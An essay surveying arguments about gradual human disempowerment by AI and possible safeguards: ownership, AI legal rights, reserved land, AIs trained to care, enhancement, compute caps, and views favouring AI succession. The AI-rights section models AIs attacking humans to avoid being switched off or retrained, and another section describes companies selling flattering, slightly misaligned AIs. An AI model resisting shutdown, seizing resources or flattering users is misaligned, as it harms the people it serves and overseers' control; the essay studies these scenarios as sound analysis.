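A village with nothing to sell to machines would keep its fields only if somebody defended its claim to them. Governments defend such claims today with police, courts and land registries, partly because they need the villagers' work and taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if that need disappeared. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence as economies and states stop needing people. This could happen without a plot by the machines or a sudden leap in their abilities.

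### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think they have at least as much influence because institutions can't run without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Firms therefore mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who usually obey the law without being forced to, and even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse to shoot. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing conscripts had a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

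States that live on oil money give some idea of what happens when rulers depend less on their people. These rulers can pay the army and buy off the elite without taxing anyone else much, and they tend to listen to their citizens less. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one, so established institutions can evidently survive a windfall. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes.

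### How the loss could feed on itself

If companies replaced most of their staff with AI, they could spend some of the profits on lobbying against restrictions and advertising that makes the change seem natural. The government would come to rely on their taxes and have less reason to oppose them. People whose incomes fell would buy less, so fewer businesses would cater to them.

Repairing one part of this system can weaken another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state while it no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-made films and news to protect its citizens, it gains more control over what they hear. Culture could also lose a safeguard. Ideologies that ruined their followers used to die out with them, but AIs could keep spreading such an ideology even after it had ruined everyone who believed it.

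Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people can grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks. If people started with 90 per cent of the spending in an economy and AIs with 10 per cent, and human spending grew by 2 per cent a year while AI spending grew by 18 per cent, each side would spend about half after 15 years. After 40 years people would be more than twice as rich as at the start, but would do less than 3 per cent of the spending. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing while they have little say in the states around them. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

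In the relative case, almost all economic activity might become "human-incomprehensible calculations directed toward human-irrelevant goals". Ordinary buying and selling could therefore lead to a world mostly devoted to things no human understood, without any one superintelligence choosing it.

### Would people just let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this story includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people notice what is happening to them and organise against it. They may react to AI before it arrives, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks this anticipation might cause the greatest upheaval.

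He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they expect AI surveillance and automated police to make it harder. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so people would have the most power to resist early on, when the harm was still hard to see.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, raises a different objection. People own the companies and the machines. If AIs cannot own property, all the income goes to human owners, and if they can, governments can tax them. Some people may lose everything, but it is more likely that a few others gain enormous power. If alignment had been solved, the leaders of a few countries and companies would also have truthful AI advisers and could agree to stop before they lost control themselves. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite solved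 alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

In a reply, Kulveit doubts that formal power would remain real. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in it. Another reader fairly points out that British kings lost their power by force rather than subtle drift, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. That history makes a violent struggle over AI seem more likely than a quiet one, though the monarchy still ended up with only the title.

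The most convincing version of the threat in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that AIs are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. To keep up with rivals, people would have to use AIs that gave them a little of what they wanted and spent more than 99 per cent of the resources on the AIs' own aims. Companies would offer AIs that flattered users and played down the problem, because those would sell best.

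Even if the objection about ownership is correct, it offers little comfort to most people, because they would depend on a small group of owners who did not need their work and might not need their votes.

### Living on what you own

Ownership is the most familiar way to live without working. An owner relies on courts to enforce her property rights and, if AIs manage her money, on those AIs to be honest. But many people own almost nothing. Trammell and Ho (2026) note in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that anyone with little saved when AI took their job would be unable to support themselves, and they compare proposals for giving everyone a share.

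The gap between owners might also keep widening. The rich tend to save more and earn better returns, but until now a shortage of labour has limited their gains. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them, while the hands gain value. Robots would remove that limit by supplying the hands. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) quotes their conclusion that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". The tax would have to be global because owners can move their wealth to wherever the tax is lowest. Everyone could still be comfortable despite extreme inequality, so whether the poorest can pay for land and energy matters more for a human niche.

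A yearly payment from the state is easy to cut. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the next year the state's highest court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the payment. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that he expects people living on such payments would become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a bigger share would be their only way to get ahead.

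*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests instead giving everyone a one-time sum, with a law that they must invest it and spend only the interest. People would then have their own income and would not need the state to redistribute money every year. But spending all the interest could still ruin them. Suppose a woman receives $1 million, earns 20 per cent a year on it and spends the whole $200,000. The economy grows by 18 per cent a year, and the rent on her home, which starts at $10,000 a year, grows with it. After about 18 years the rent takes her entire income. To keep pace, she would have to reinvest nine-tenths of her interest and live on $20,000 in the first year. She could manage that, but only under a stricter rule than the proposed one.

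### Rights that AIs would also want to keep

A legal right is safer if the stronger side benefits from it too. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as corporations already can. They do not rest the case on whether AIs deserve these rights. Their concern is that people and AIs with different goals would otherwise have good reason to attack each other, and they illustrate it with a game:

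| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

An "attack" by humans includes switching the AI off or retraining it. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they could have had.

Promising not to switch AIs off would not reliably solve this, because people would gain from breaking the promise and the AIs would know it. A promise not to wipe each other out would be no better, since nobody would be left to sue. Courts can, however, enforce small bargains, such as computing power in return for a medicine. In this game, if each side expected such trades to be worth more than 2,000 to it over the years, a surprise attack would no longer pay:

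3,000 + 2,000 = 5,000

Peace would still need trust. An AI that expected to be attacked would do better to attack as well, since it would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing each side that the other meant to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their scheme would fail under some conditions. It requires people to have something to offer, which would have to be labour once AIs had bought all the resources they wanted. If AIs were short of the same energy people need to live, they would gain more by taking it than by trading. An AI powerful enough to defeat humans without losses would have no reason to trade. To delay the arrival of such an AI, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves without human oversight.

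Another of their examples shows how much depends on the balance of power. Suppose that a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more. But if the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, it could expect

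0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

of everything. It would accept peace only if people kept no more than about 2 per cent. Two per cent of the solar system would be ample, but the figure would fall towards zero as the AI grew stronger.

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested another reason for AIs to respect human property. AIs that needed property law among themselves might hesitate to undermine it by robbing people. Similarly, workers today could easily rob the retired but rarely do, partly because the laws that protect pensioners also protect everyone else. History gives some reason for doubt, since a legal system can protect its powerful members well and still leave others out. Settlers in the United States took property seriously among themselves, yet in 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans could not sell their land to private buyers, because they had only a right to occupy it.

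AIs might also run that system. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AIs to be subject to the law and to help write, interpret and enforce it. He hopes people and AIs will reshape it together. But if AI judges decided cases and AI police carried out the rulings, people's rights would depend on what those AIs wanted.

### Land set aside for people

Reserved territory would suit people who had nothing to trade. Wolfram's picture of living beside AIs as we live beside nature and Conitzer's sacred ant hill both depend on the AIs leaving us somewhere to live. A far stronger society can do this, as India does for the few dozen or few hundred people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. India gets almost nothing from the islanders, who could not defeat its navy, yet it forbids anyone to approach the island and uses patrols to keep visitors away.

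A promise of land is safest where nobody stronger wants what is on it. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of Dakota to the Sioux by treaty. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land three years later. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the hills. A superintelligent AI might find a use for almost any land, which would make a promise to people harder to rely on.

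A reserve for humans would also need protection from what happened outside its borders. Heat from machines elsewhere could ruin its harvests, and solar collectors in space could block its sunlight. Whoever protected it would have to limit what AIs did across the planet and perhaps beyond. That protector would probably have to be an AI itself, or a group of AIs that had agreed to restrain one another.

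### AIs made to care

Ownership, law and territory all need an enforcer with some reason to act. While people are useful or dangerous to the enforcer, they can give it that reason. Once they are neither, it would have to value people or some promise it had made to them. Developers might therefore train AIs to care what happens to people, and a strong AI that did could uphold their ownership, laws and territory even if they had nothing to give in return.

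Nobody could force a superintelligence to keep caring about people. Training might fail to make it care in the first place, or competition might favour AIs that don't. A superintelligence might also care only about some people, such as its owners.

General kindness might not be enough either. Duvenaud warns that the resources that support one person might run millions of virtual beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally better. Keeping a "legacy human" alive might then look irresponsible, and an AI that tried to do as much good as possible for everyone could replace us for that reason. People would be safer with an AI that was attached to them the way parents are attached to their children, whom they do not usually swap for more deserving ones, at least if the AI was attached to all people.

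Care is the only one of the four foundations that could last no matter how far AI surpassed people, but it is also the one people know least about how to build. The others would be most useful earlier, while people still had bargaining power and could insist on better evidence about an AI's values before giving it more control.

### Could people keep up by changing themselves?

Some people hope to avoid the problem by becoming as capable as the machines. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, argues that people dominate the Earth because they occupy a "cognitive niche", surviving by their intelligence, and that machines may now push them out of it. One response, which he calls the cyborg utopia, is to try to keep the niche by using implants and other enhancements.

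Biology would make human enhancement slow. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and his colleagues estimated that parents who chose the highest-scoring embryo from a batch would raise their child's expected IQ by only about 2.5 points, and the child would take some twenty years to grow up. Developers now release new AI models every few months. Brain implants could improve faster, but a fast link to a computer would not necessarily make the brain itself faster. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about ten bits a second, far below the rate at which their senses take in information.

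An implant could get round the slowness of brain tissue by doing the thinking itself. But if it did 99 per cent of the work, a competitor could save money by leaving out the person, much as chess programs came to play better without a human partner. A whole brain copied into a computer could run faster because it would no longer depend on slow tissue, but it would have to compete with AIs designed without human memories or family attachments.

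Whether an enhanced person would still have a human place depends on why she changed. If she gets an implant because she wants to understand a difficult proof, and could stop there, she still has a human life with a new ability in it. But someone who must accept every upgrade or lose her home has a place only as long as she keeps turning into something else. Anyone who refused enhancement would need one of the other foundations, so enhancement could at best reduce the number of people who relied on them.

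### Not building such agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks people should make their choice much earlier. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues against building AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence, because people could not control it and it would become a "replacement species". He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three, such as a very capable program that only designs drugs.

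He proposes that governments track the computing power used for AI and cap it by law, with safeguards built into the chips. He thinks this is practical because only a few companies make the necessary chips. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. He does not permanently rule out more independent AI, but wants humanity to decide together whether to build it, once people know how to do so safely.

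This would protect a human place better than any of the four foundations, because institutions would still need people. But it would be hard to maintain. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A cap set at a hundredth of the dangerous level would stop working after a little over four years unless governments kept lowering it. Salib and Goldstein say a ban might be wise if it were feasible, but they see political and military obstacles, since each country fears its rivals will go ahead. AI agents were still fairly limited when Aguirre wrote in March 2025, but autonomy has since become one of the main things developers sell.

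In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) are less concerned with stopping AI at a particular level. They expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. They take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They want to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

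If they are right, people would have more time to settle who owns AI and what the law allows it to do. Their argument fits hospitals and ministries well, because AI cannot transform them until their staff change how they work. It fits less well for a new company with no human staff and no old habits to change. Such companies could spread quickly if the law let them, so whether institutions set the pace of change depends partly on what they permit.

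### Handing over to a successor

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of teaching machines by trial and error, thinks people do not need to remain the most powerful beings. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AIs or enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. His reasons were that humanity has no single authority that could set a common course, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He thinks we could regard these successors as our offspring and be proud of them.

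Elon Musk made a similar point on 5 October 2026, when he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it. Musk did not say in the post that people should die out, but his comparison implies that they would have nothing left to do after the handover, and many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us.

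The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, replies that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI to take over. Torres doubts that explaining the benefits would change their minds, and argues that enthusiasts have not thought hard enough about how the handover would happen. Aguirre likewise says that large majorities, when asked, do not want AI that would replace them. This objection would stand even if the successors were admirable, just as a daughter's wisdom gives her no right to her father's house while he is living in it.

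Sutton's prediction is also weaker than it looks, since the cleverest people do not run most countries today. Even if the most intelligent beings did tend to gain power, that would not show that anyone should welcome it. It would be difficult to judge whether a successor was worthy, especially if its interests were beyond human concepts, because people might not be able to tell whether it was doing something wonderful or something pointless. It might also feel nothing, and so be unable to enjoy what it achieved. Supporters of the handover would have to take its value on trust, and people could not reverse the decision if it turned out to be wrong.

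### Would a safe niche be worth having?

Suppose people had a secure place, with plenty of everything and machines that left them free. Danaher thinks they should be glad to lose their jobs, because he considers most work bad for the people who do it. He worries more that their efforts would stop making a difference to anything important, a problem he calls severance. For example, if machines do all the science, no person can discover the cure for a disease.

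In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do almost anything and people govern themselves well. Even hobbies might seem pointless there. A woman who runs to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and a machine could choose clothes she would like more than those she chose herself. A parent might wonder whether a robot would bring up the children better.

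Bostrom argues that people could still feel pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things they enjoyed for their own sake. They could also create purposes by accepting rules, as players of a game do. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that dropped it in would not help her. Danaher also favours a life built largely around games over the cyborg's struggle to stay ahead.

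People would not have to invent all of their purposes. A widow who visits her husband's grave cannot send a machine in her place, because what matters is that she goes. Someone who has promised to sing at a friend's wedding has to do the singing. Bostrom thinks traditions and relationships could give people many such reasons to do things themselves.

Evidence about life without work is mixed. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, and many of the men lost track of their days. But they were poor, and nearly everyone around them believed a man ought to have a job. Having money without that stigma seems to do people good. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that Swedes who had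 won large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives even years later. Most of the winners kept working, though, and they lived in a country that needed people to work.

Nobody could give people back the chance to do something the world badly needed and no one else could do. But most people today never cure a disease or save a city, and their lives are not worthless. They would lose less than a scientist or a nurse who had built her life around being needed.

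Self-government is harder to replace with games. Kulveit and colleagues compare people under total disempowerment to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. A comfortable reserve could be much like that farm if machines decided everything. Residents who ran their own town might choose a worse bus timetable than an AI would, but the decision would be theirs, and they could argue about it and change it the next year.
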